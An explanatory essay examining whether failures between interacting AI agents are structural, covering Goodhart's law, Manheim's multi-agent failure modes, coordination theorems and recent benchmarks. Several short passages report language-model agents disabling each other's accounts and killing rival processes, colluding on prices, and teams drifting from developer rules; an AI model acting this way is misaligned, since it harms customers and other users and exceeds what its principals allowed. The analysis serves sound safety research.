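# Are failures between AI agents fundamental, and can better design of each agent remove them?

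## What is a multi-agent failure, and what would make one fundamental?

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may be a pricing program, a company, or a language model that can run code and send messages. When several agents act in the same world, each one's results depend partly on the others, and the joint result can be bad even though every agent does its own job. Some AI safety researchers argue that such failures come from the structure of the interaction and would persist however much the individual agents improved. Others think that most of the feared cases are ordinary failures to make a single system do what its owner wants.

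A small case shows most of the features of a multi-agent failure. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) tracked the prices that two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, set for new copies of an out-of-print biology book. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy in stock and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed the margin.

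Either rule is sensible against a rival whose price stays fixed, but together they form a loop that multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every round. At one round a day, a price of $100 passes $23 million in about 52 days. The book peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, and a day later profnath's price was down to $106.23. Kent Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April.

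The principal of an agent is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, in this case a bookseller. Single-agent alignment is how well one agent does what its own principal wants, leaving aside the results of its interactions with other agents. Both sellers presumably wanted to sell books at a profit. A simple program cannot optimise that goal directly, so it targets a metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Here the metric was the ratio of a seller's price to its rival's. Both programs kept hitting their ratios long after the prices had risen beyond what any buyer would pay.

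*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) uses this gap between metric and goal to define a multi-agent optimisation failure. Such a failure occurs when the actions of one or more other agents cause an agent that can do well in some circumstances to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. It requires neither malice nor a breakdown of the whole system.

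One of Manheim's models shows how this can happen among agents that share a goal. Each agent *i* controls a quantity *x*ᵢ and cannot see the others' quantities. Every agent's goal is worth *a* + Σ*x*ᵢ while the total Σ*x*ᵢ is at most a threshold *T*, and *a* − Σ*x*ᵢ when the total is above it. Suppose *a* is 0, *T* is 10, and three fishing fleets each raise their catch from 3 to 4. The total goes from 9 to 12, the fish stock collapses, and the value to each fleet drops from 9 to −12. Each fleet's own metric, its catch, went up, and a single fleet's catch of 4 could not have crossed the threshold by itself.

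Manheim's definition requires that the failing agent hurt itself, so it leaves out cartels, whose members profit by overcharging customers. We can include both kinds of failure by defining a multi-agent failure more widely, as a bad result that depends on the actions of two or more agents and that none of them would have produced alone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of these failures. It sorts them by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

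Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues use "same" strictly, so members of a team that wins or loses together have the same goal, but two agents that each want to win the same prize do not. For example, if everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching sides alone. This makes driving on the left an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Everyone driving on the right is also an equilibrium. Two skilled drivers from countries with different conventions can collide, even though both want to avoid a crash, because each follows the convention that works at home.

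Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for failures between agents whose goals differ but overlap. An outcome counts as conflict if another available outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and rival fleets emptying a fishery. Many conflicts are social dilemmas, in which each agent makes the best choice for itself and all end up worse off than they would have under another available outcome.

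*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a recent example. Experimenters asked three copies of the same model to translate one piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The agents interpreted one another's work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes.

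Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, such as between competing sellers. In another Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still used the public listings to match prices to the penny.

Hammond and colleagues expect better agents to help more with some of these failures than with others. Miscoordination should ease as systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other, since avoiding it serves every agent's objectives. In conflict and collusion, the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired result, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

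### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call multi-agent failures fundamental may be making any of three claims, which need quite different evidence.

The strongest meaning of "fundamental" is that no possible agents could avoid the failure. Only a proof covering all possible agents could establish this, and one example of agents that avoid the failure would refute it. Manheim sometimes writes as if this were true, calling the failures "fundamental to interaction between complex agents" because every agent must work with a simplified model of the others. But Manheim also calls them "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated" in the same paper, which an inescapable failure could not be. The charitable reading is that Manheim expects these general types of failure to keep occurring, though any particular failure may be preventable.

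A proof that no general method can check whether agents are safe does not show that safe agents cannot be built. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent able to run arbitrary programs, whether it will ever run a dangerous one. (For agents with bounded memory and running time, an algorithm exists, but the problem is still intractable in the worst case.) This limits what an inspector can establish about an arbitrary agent, but a designer can still build an agent that only ever runs one harmless program, and Franco and Gershenson's own proofs use such agents.

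A weaker claim is that the failure is structural, meaning that improving the agents one at a time cannot remove it while the interaction between them stays the same. We can test this by improving a single agent, holding the interaction fixed, and checking whether the failure goes away. The price spiral in the bookselling case was a multi-agent failure, but it was not structural, because one better agent could have prevented it. Eisen points out that neither pricing program had a sanity check. If profnath's program had capped its price at $200, bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254 (1.270589 times $200), with no change to its own rule.

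The argument that some failures are structural usually relies on the idea of equilibrium. In an equilibrium that is bad for everyone, an agent gains nothing by changing its behavior alone, even if it becomes better at serving its own principal. The failure may still be fixable, because someone can change the interaction, for instance by setting a catch quota that binds every fishing fleet.

Experiments test the structural claim less directly than their titles suggest. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which a fixed set of agents speak can change the group's decisions dramatically, even when all of them are told to follow the same standards. The paper concludes that improving the components does not reliably make the system safe. The result shows that the arrangement matters a great deal for those agents. But testing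 the structural claim requires the reverse experiment, which would vary the agents within a fixed arrangement, because a better agent might well be less sensitive to who spoke before it.

The most modest of the three claims is that present methods do not remove the failure. Tests of current systems can settle this claim, and most of the recent evidence is about it. Much of that evidence concerns whether properties compose. A property composes if the group has it whenever every member does. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, William Anderson notes that a group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and may have one that none of them has, such as a dangerous capability.

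One agent might write programs but have no means of running them, while another writes nothing and runs whatever appears in a shared folder. Each may be harmless on its own, but together they could produce and run a harmful program. Franco and Gershenson state the general result that agents which are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. This rules out a guarantee that every group of safe agents will be safe, but it does not imply that all such groups, or even most, will be unsafe.

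How often this happens with real models has to be measured. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single model with a team built from copies of it on 12 business and software tasks. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less closely. They conclude that combining aligned agents does not "by default" produce an aligned team, though they say they do not claim that every model has this gap.

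Findings like these can also go out of date quickly. In the three-way fight over programming languages, most runs with two of Anthropic's older models ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had locked the others out first. The task was the same, so this change is evidence against generalizing from the older models' failures to all agents.

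### What counts as an aligned agent

Hammond and colleagues define alignment narrowly, as an AI system acting on its principal's values and preferences. (Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean that a system does good.) Hammond and colleagues hold that alignment in the narrow sense is not enough, because capable agents that are each aligned with their principal can produce disastrous outcomes, however similar their objectives are. This claim doesn't include an estimate of how often that will happen.

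They concede that aligned agents can do less when their principals are badly at odds. But they reply that truly zero-sum situations seem to be rare, and that well-meaning people are still often drawn into conflicts. Their main remedy is research on agents that can cooperate on behalf of their principals. That is a change to the agents, so they cannot be arguing that no possible agents would do better.

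Defenders of the opposing view accept that aligned agents can have trouble coordinating, as people and firms do. They expect this trouble to resemble the human kind and to respond to similar remedies. They think aligning each system well would remove most of the danger that is special to AI, because an aligned agent should warn its principal about a course that ends badly for the principal. If a series of decisions by AI-run companies leaves the companies' own shareholders dead or powerless, they argue, the systems were probably not serving those shareholders.

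That last inference may be sound if someone can point to the decisions where the systems went wrong, but it may also rest only on the outcome. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) explains why the outcome alone is not enough to support it. Writers use "misaligned" both for behaviour that departs from a specified target and for behaviour that turns out to do harm. If harm alone proves that some agent was misaligned, then "aligned agents do not cause disasters" is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

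Appeals to intention make this slide easy because an intention can be an explicit instruction, a broader aim, or a result the user would have endorsed on reflection. After a disaster, almost anything can pass for unintended. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If transformers later contribute to a catastrophe, anyone who judges alignment by consequences must then call the system misaligned, and it is unclear how many years they should wait before judging. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by considering what a person could have known when they acted.

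The opposite mistake is to call agents aligned because their developer trained them to be, and then blame every bad result on their interaction. Großmann, who argues that alignment does not compose, admits that the studies cited for this claim use different notions of alignment and that none shows its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

Alignment therefore has to mean matching a target that someone set in advance. Shen and colleagues use such a target when they score both the single model and the team against principles the developer had already published. We can judge the booksellers the same way. Suppose profnath's owner had written down beforehand that the program should undercut the cheapest rival and never set a price higher than a buyer might pay. Anyone who read the program would have seen that it had no price ceiling and could have called it misaligned before it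 changed any prices. If the owner had asked only for the undercutting, the program was aligned with a careless instruction, even though the price reached $23 million.

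## Does every agent's limited model of the others make failure unavoidable?

A ceiling would have stopped the biology book's price at a few hundred dollars, but only a programmer who foresaw the loop between the two sellers would have added one. Manheim argues that designers will keep missing such loops, because every agent acts on a simplified model of the world and the other agents are the hardest part to model accurately.

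The argument begins with the premise that the world is too large for any agent, human or machine, to consider every possibility. Even the board game Go has more possible games than the universe has atoms. Machine learning succeeds because a system can approximate most relationships without seeing every case, but the approximation may be badly wrong for cases very different from those it learned from.

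Other agents make the modelling harder because they have models too. Manheim's example is Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player holds two private cards and all players share five on the table. With two players, there are about 2.8 × 10¹² possible deals. Without betting, a player would only need to estimate the chance of holding the better hand. But a bet reveals something about the bettor's cards, and the opponent revises their estimate accordingly. The bettor knows this, and may bluff with a weak hand or underbet a strong one to draw more money into the pot. So each player needs a model of how the other decides, and that model has to include the other's model of them.

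Optimisation then makes the errors matter, because an agent that searches hard for a high score ends up in unusual situations, where its model is least reliable. Its actions also change the system it learned about, and when several agents optimise at once, each changes the system for the others. Manheim concludes that "the prerequisites for these failures are necessarily present" wherever agents interact without coordination in a complex enough system.

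A limited model of other agents is a prerequisite for these failures, but it doesn't guarantee them. Programs already play two-player poker better than people do, despite the trillions of possible deals and the bluffing. To conclude that bad results are unavoidable because every model is wrong somewhere, we also need some reason to think the errors will be large and will occur where they do harm.

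### How optimisation makes a small error matter

Part of that reason comes from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several ways in which pursuing a metric can break its link to the goal. Manheim's later paper takes four single-agent failures from this work.

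In a regressional failure, the metric equals the goal plus some noise. An employer who hires the candidate with the top test score selects for both skill and luck on the day. Suppose skill and luck both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 points above average can then be expected to be only 2 points above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. But it does no harm in this example, since each extra point of score still adds half a point of expected skill.

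Whether pushing a metric too far does harm elsewhere depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it damages the goal. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which version holds. Long tails, which make huge errors more likely, favour the strong version.

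Two more failures occur when an agent pushes the metric beyond the range in which it learned. In the first, an insufficient model, the agent learned a simplification that fit within that range, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship itself is different outside that range. For instance, wind speed varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

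In the remaining single-agent failure, the causal one, the agent's own intervention breaks the relationship it relied on. A company might use a map of wind speeds to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this can happen even if the map was correct.

They also describe adversarial cases, in which a second agent causes the collapse. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Manheim reclassifies these cases as multi-agent failures.

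A blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use, and that the regressional case does not seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection matters for Manheim's argument because Manheim and Garrabrant call only the regressional failure unavoidable. They say insufficient models fail because they are simplified, not because it is fundamentally impossible to build an accurate enough estimator. So the failure with the strongest case for being unavoidable can be quite mild, and a better-informed designer could avoid some of the more destructive ones.

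### Accidental steering

Manheim sorts the multi-agent failures into five modes:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push the system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, and this sets off one of the single-agent failures.
- Coordination failure: agents with compatible goals clash, for instance by spending money on a contest for resources that they could have spent on using them.
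- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent finds the cases that a victim's model gets wrong and steers towards them.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence.
- Goal co-option: an opponent controls the computer or data that a victim relies on, and changes its goal or its output.

In an earlier blog post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the list was complete and free of overlaps but was not sure of either. The paper calls the list "conceptually complete" but notes that most of its examples involve only two parties. It also attributes all five modes to models that do not fully account for the behaviour of other agents. That seems wrong for goal co-option, since an intruder who controls the victim's computer can override even a perfect model.

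Accidental steering is the best test of the argument, because it can happen without malice or conflicting goals. The three fishing fleets that emptied their fishery were an example. A version with four fleets shows more clearly what the agents would have to know to avoid the collapse. As before, the value to every fleet equals the total catch if that total is at most a threshold *T* of 10, and minus the total catch if it is higher. No fleet can catch more than 4, so none could cross the threshold by itself.

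| Catch per fleet | Total catch | Value to each fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2.6 | 10.4 | −10.4 |
| 3.0 | 12.0 | −12.0 |

Up to a catch of 2.5 each, the metric and the goal rise together, so a fleet that learns from experience finds that catching more has always been better. The best result comes at 2.5, but a slight further increase wipes out everything. No single fleet could have pushed the system into this regime alone.

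How avoidable the failure is depends on what the fleets know. If each fleet knows the threshold and that there are four fleets, and expects the others to reason the same way, it can divide 10 by 4 and catch 2.5 without seeing the others or talking to them.

A fleet with a poor model of the others can still protect itself by catching less. Suppose it thinks the other three are equally likely to catch 6, 7.5 or 9 in total. If it treats the middle figure as certain, it catches 2.5. The stock then collapses one time in three, and the average value is about 2.3. If it catches only 1, the total never passes 10, and the average value is 8.5. A fleet with perfect knowledge of the others would get 10 every time, so the cautious fleet falls 1.5 short and the overconfident one 7.7, even though they have the same model. Most of the overconfident fleet's shortfall comes from ignoring the uncertainty,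 which a designer can address without improving the model.

The fleets can also undo an overshoot. If all four catch 3, any one of them can bring the total from 12 to 10 by cutting its catch to 1. If five fleets catch 3 each, the total is 15 and it takes two fleets to save the stock. The first stops fishing, which raises the value from −15 to −12, and the second cuts its catch to 1, which raises the value to 10. Each cut benefits the fleet that makes it, because all the fleets share the goal. Improving the agents one at a time removes the failure, so accidental steering is not structural in this model.

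This does require fleets to pursue the shared goal and not just their own catch. They must also learn about the threshold before crossing it because, as Manheim notes, a collapsed fish population recovers very slowly.

Manheim cites the spiraling price of a book on Amazon to show that even the simplest systems can have runaway dynamics. The example does show that, but it gives little support to a claim about complex agents, since even a basic sanity check would have stopped the spiral.

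### What the Conant–Ashby theorem proves

Manheim also appeals to a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which set out to show that nothing can control a system well without modelling it. Manheim infers from this that if a system is more complex than an agent's model of it, any attempt to control the system will be imperfect.

In the theorem, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator takes an action *R*, and the state and action together determine an outcome *Z*. For a thermostat, *S* is the weather, *R* is heating or cooling, and *Z* is the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem,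 the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

The proof is short. Suppose a thermostat sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't in the same weather, and so produces two different temperatures. If it always produced whichever of the two is more common overall in that weather instead, the overall distribution of temperatures would be more uneven and have lower entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never lets one state lead to two outcomes. It might still choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby treat this as needless complexity. Without that random choice, each state leads to exactly one action.

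The theorem doesn't compare the complexity of the regulator with that of the system. The function *h* can send a million different states to the same action. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator can be "good" in this sense while doing the same thing whatever the system does, which hardly amounts to modelling it. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F is also good by the entropy standard. Manheim's version doesn't follow from the theorem, whose actual contrapositive is that a regulator whose action is not a function of the state is either not optimal or not the simplest.

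Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. He objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator that merely copies that state would count as a model.

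In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues agree that the old theorem falls short of its title, and they prove a different one. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once inside. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having and updating beliefs about its environment, but those beliefs may be trivial.

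With a price cap of $200, the bookseller profnath's pricing program would meet this definition. Once profnath's price is at most $200 and bordeebook's is at most about $254, both prices stay within those limits. An observer could describe the program as believing that its rival's price is below $254, and it needs no better model to prevent the spiral.

Wentworth's repaired theorem is more useful to Manheim. It describes a regulator that receives information in two parts. The regulator must store a summary of the first part before it learns from the second which decision it faces, and it should store as little as possible. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the smallest summary that always allows the best choice is equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the first part.

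A pricing program can manage without such a summary because it faces one kind of decision. An agent that trades, negotiates and shares work with strangers faces many kinds, so to act optimally it probably needs something close to a real model of those strangers. But the theorem covers only optimal choice, not how much an agent loses by keeping a somewhat worse summary.

### Agents that are smaller than their world

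*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, provides the most fundamental support for Manheim's argument. Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, acts on it only through a controller, and may be able to hold a complete model of it in mind. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it is smaller than that world and cannot contain an exact model of it.

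This causes problems for learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and shifts its confidence towards those that best predict its observations. Many guarantees about such learners assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. When it isn't, the learner's beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad.

Other agents can be harder to model because they react to predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate. The same contradiction would arise if two rock-paper-scissors players could each predict the other better than chance. If two programs each run the other to find out what it will do, they enter an infinite loop.

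Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players choose at random. If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, neither gains by changing strategy, and both can have a correct view of the game. But this solution assumes the players have the correct view without explaining how they could have learned it. To learn it, each would have to start with beliefs that give the other's true behaviour a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant call this the grain of truth problem.

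Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano described a very general solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. Agents with such an oracle can reason about one another without paradox, but they need unlimited computing power. So mutual modelling is possible in principle. Real agents fall short of it because their computing power is limited, and the practical question is how much worse they perform as a result.

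Even if none of a learner's hypotheses about its partner is true, its total prediction error can exceed that of a good approximate hypothesis by only a limited amount. Suppose the learner gives such a hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1024. Its error on each prediction, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. However long the interaction lasts, its total error will be at most 10 bits (log₂ 1024) higher than if it had used only that hypothesis from the start.

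Demski and Garrabrant warn that this guarantee doesn't extend to actions. For AIXI, an idealised agent that learns in this way, the known proofs that it acts well still assume that one of its hypotheses is true. A learner may predict its partner fairly well and still be wrong about the fact its decision depends on, such as the point at which the fish stock collapses.

On the other hand, an agent can sometimes do well without predicting anything. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random breaks even on average against every opponent, despite having no idea what the opponent will do.

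### In what sense the failures are unavoidable

Manheim's published abstract describes the failures as "in some senses unavoidable". This is true of errors, since a limited agent that meets others in an open-ended setting will sometimes misjudge them, and its designer cannot list all the ways in advance. It doesn't follow that the errors must be harmful. Manheim also writes that the dynamics behind the failures "seem unavoidable" only as long as the problems of embedded agency remain unaddressed. Better theory might therefore change this conclusion, which fits the paper's closing statement that designers can avoid or mitigate the failures they anticipate.

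The paper also predicts that the problems will inevitably worsen as systems become more complex and more of them go into use. This prediction needs separate evidence. More capable agents can reach unfamiliar states faster, but they may also model one another better, and the argument from limited models doesn't show which effect will be larger.

The first remedy Manheim considers is limiting how hard each agent optimises. A satisficing agent stops at a result that is good enough. A related design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of its options instead of taking the best. Manheim expects such designs to help prevent accidental over-optimisation and to stop an agent from exploiting others. But he doesn't think they defend an agent against exploiters or prevent systemic failures that come from the interaction between agents. In the fishing model, for example, five fleets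 that each settle for a catch of 2 keep the total exactly at the threshold of 10. If a sixth fleet does the same, the total reaches 12 and the stock collapses.

Boxing, which means cutting an AI system off from the outside world, prevents multi-agent failures by preventing interaction. Manheim accepts that this works if the system cannot escape, but is unsure whether anyone can prevent escape. Boxing also rules out most of the uses people build agents for. A milder option is to prove that an agent stays within safe limits. Researchers have done this for self-driving cars, where the physics of avoiding a collision is well understood, but Manheim expects difficulties in domains that are less so.

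Manheim is less optimistic about human oversight, which he says is already infeasible for many systems and is unlikely to prevent exploitation any better than people can prevent it among themselves.

Manheim sees aligning each agent's goal as the main long-term approach to safety, but he doesn't consider it a complete solution when there are several agents. In an earlier version of the paper, *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems* (2018), he warns that even cooperative goals do not guarantee how a system of agents will behave. He also worries that the complexity of human values will always leave openings for exploitation.

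Alignment helps in the fishing model because a fleet has a reason to hold back, and to ask what the others are catching, only if it cares about the shared stock. But an aligned fleet may still not know where the threshold is or how many other fleets there are. To address this, Manheim suggests built-in failsafes and agents that fail gracefully. For example, a fleet could keep its catch to 1 until it hears from the others. Up to ten such fleets could share the fishery safely without any model of one another.

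## Can agents that share a goal still fail together?

The fishing fleets shared a goal, and any one of them could correct a small overshoot by catching less. Other failures between agents that share a goal are harder to correct. Suppose two programs must exchange a file, and each has to choose format A or B before hearing from the other. The exchange works only if they choose the same format, and both value success equally.

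| | Second program chooses A | Second program chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First program chooses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First program chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equally good equilibria, one where both programs choose A and one where both choose B. A rational program chooses A if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to choose A. But the game gives it no basis for predicting that, because its partner faces the same problem. Better alignment doesn't help, since the programs already have the same goal. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that the only pair of strategies that treats all the players and options alike is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. With *n* options, they then match with probability 1/*n*, which is half the time here.

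This failure isn't structural. If one program commits to A, it gains nothing while its partner still chooses at random, but the partner can then do better by choosing A too.

A small change to the numbers makes the failure structural. Suppose format A is worth 2 to both programs, format B is worth only 1, and both currently use B. A program that switches alone drops from 1 to 0, so neither can improve the outcome by itself. Manheim notes that bad equilibria like this can be stable even among agents that share goals. If the programs exchange files every day, one could switch first, accept a loss for a day, and let the other follow. If they exchange files only once, they need some way to agree beforehand.

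### Why messages may not be enough

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, use the coordinated attack problem to explain how agents can fail to agree even when they can send messages. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured on the way, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. The generals have no conflict of interest. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* treats them as one team with identical utilities, playing against an environment that controls whether messages arrive.

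The first general sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. The first general doesn't know this, so the second sends an acknowledgement. The second then doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough to guarantee that they attack together. Suppose some plan works with *k* + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument implies that the plan would work with no messages, which is impossible because the second general would never have heard of the attack.

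The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* states two theorems. First, in any correct plan, the generals attack only when the attack is common knowledge. Second, when delivery isn't guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge that wouldn't have been so without any messages. The generals therefore never attack if their plan rules out any risk of a lone attack.

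No improvement to the generals gets around this, so in one sense the result is as fundamental as any in the field. But the result depends on requiring certainty. Suppose each messenger gets through nine times in ten, independently of the others. The first general could send three messengers and attack regardless, while the second attacks if any of them arrives. The risk of a lone attack is then one in a thousand. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* cautions that this probability is often hard to estimate in the real situations behind the puzzle. Halpern and Moses also show that in many practical cases agents can attain weaker kinds of shared knowledge, which are enough for them to act within a bounded time of each other or just eventually. Manheim writes that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", a much broader claim than these theorems establish.

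Agents can also have common knowledge from the start. Halpern and Moses give the example of a red traffic light, whose meaning is common knowledge among licensed drivers. The equivalent in a computer network is information that a designer puts into every machine before it joins.

### Planning for agents that see different things

Finding a good joint plan can be very hard even when agents have no doubt about which equilibrium to aim for. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, study a team whose members each see only part of a changing world and choose actions based on their own past observations. All the members want the highest total reward over a fixed number of steps. The problem is to decide whether some joint plan reaches a given reward.

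| Who sees what | Difficulty of the planning problem |
|---|---|
| One agent sees everything | P-complete |
| One agent sees part | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents each see their own part | NEXP-complete |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. Problems in P have algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Exact algorithms for the single agent with partial sight take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues prove that no polynomial algorithm exists for the team's problem, and solving it probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

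The jump occurs because a lone agent can compress its whole history into one estimate of the state of the world. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that a team member generally can't, because what it should do also depends on what its teammates have seen and will do as a result.

The proof takes a known hard puzzle, covering a huge grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles fit, and turns it into a team task. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it. They incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit for neighbouring squares. Since neither knows which square the other saw, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same complete and valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the task takes about 40 steps, but the tiling has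 to cover 1,048,576 squares.

Whoever computes the plan faces this difficulty, and Bernstein and colleagues assume a central planner who knows the whole problem in advance. It also applies to finding the exact optimum in the worst case, so a team may do well with an approximate plan. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is NP-complete, a much lower complexity class, in the special case where the agents' actions and observations don't affect one another and the agents together see the whole state.

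The jump in complexity disappears if agents can share everything they observe without penalty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves that the team's problem is then PSPACE-complete, the same as for one agent with partial sight. A central controller that receives every observation and chooses every action also removes the jump, because the team then works as a single agent. The team still has to plan under uncertainty about its environment, but no longer about what each member knows.

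In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for teams of simulated robots, language models also coordinated better when one planner received all the agents' observations and histories than when each agent planned from its own. The average success rate across models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, though the strongest models were comparatively stable.

Agents that can message each other may still fail to pool what they know, however. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked on a separate copy and could message the other at any time. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

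Messages between the agents reduced clashing edits but made no significant difference to success. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. When Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand, they attributed 42% to an agent that had heard its partner's plan and then worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. They suggest that training may contribute, because models learn to distrust claims they can't check. That is sensible with an unknown user, but an agent also can't check what its partner says about unfinished work on a separate copy.

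Letting the agents copy each other's code created a different problem. In runs that the CooperBench (2026) project published in May, 32% of the pairs that could do this ended with identical code, because both agents had settled on the same feature and lost the other.

The loss from working in pairs isn't inevitable, even with the same model. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising teams of agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features. A single agent completed 26 pairs, two ordinary peers completed 13, and two peers using Relic completed 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to show that two agents do better than one, but the rise from 13 to 28 shows that much of the loss came from how the agents worked together.

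### Bidding against an ally

Agents with the same goal can also waste resources by competing for them. In Manheim's model of resource contention, each agent splits a limited budget between bidding for a shared resource and using the share it wins. Shares are proportional to bids, and every agent's goal is the total value they all produce.

Suppose two laboratories are looking for the same cure and bid for shares of a computing cluster. Each has a budget of 10. Manheim doesn't specify the value of using the shared resource, so assume a laboratory's output is the budget it has left after bidding times its share of the cluster. If both bid the same amount *c*, each gets half the cluster and their total output is 10 − *c*, so they should both bid almost nothing.

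But suppose neither laboratory knows that the other is working on the same cure, so each counts the other's output as worthless. Against a rival's bid of *b*, a laboratory then chooses its own bid *c* to maximise (10 − *c*) × *c*/(*c* + *b*). The bids settle at 3.33 each, and total output is 6.67. The laboratories split the resource evenly but lose a third of the possible value to bidding.

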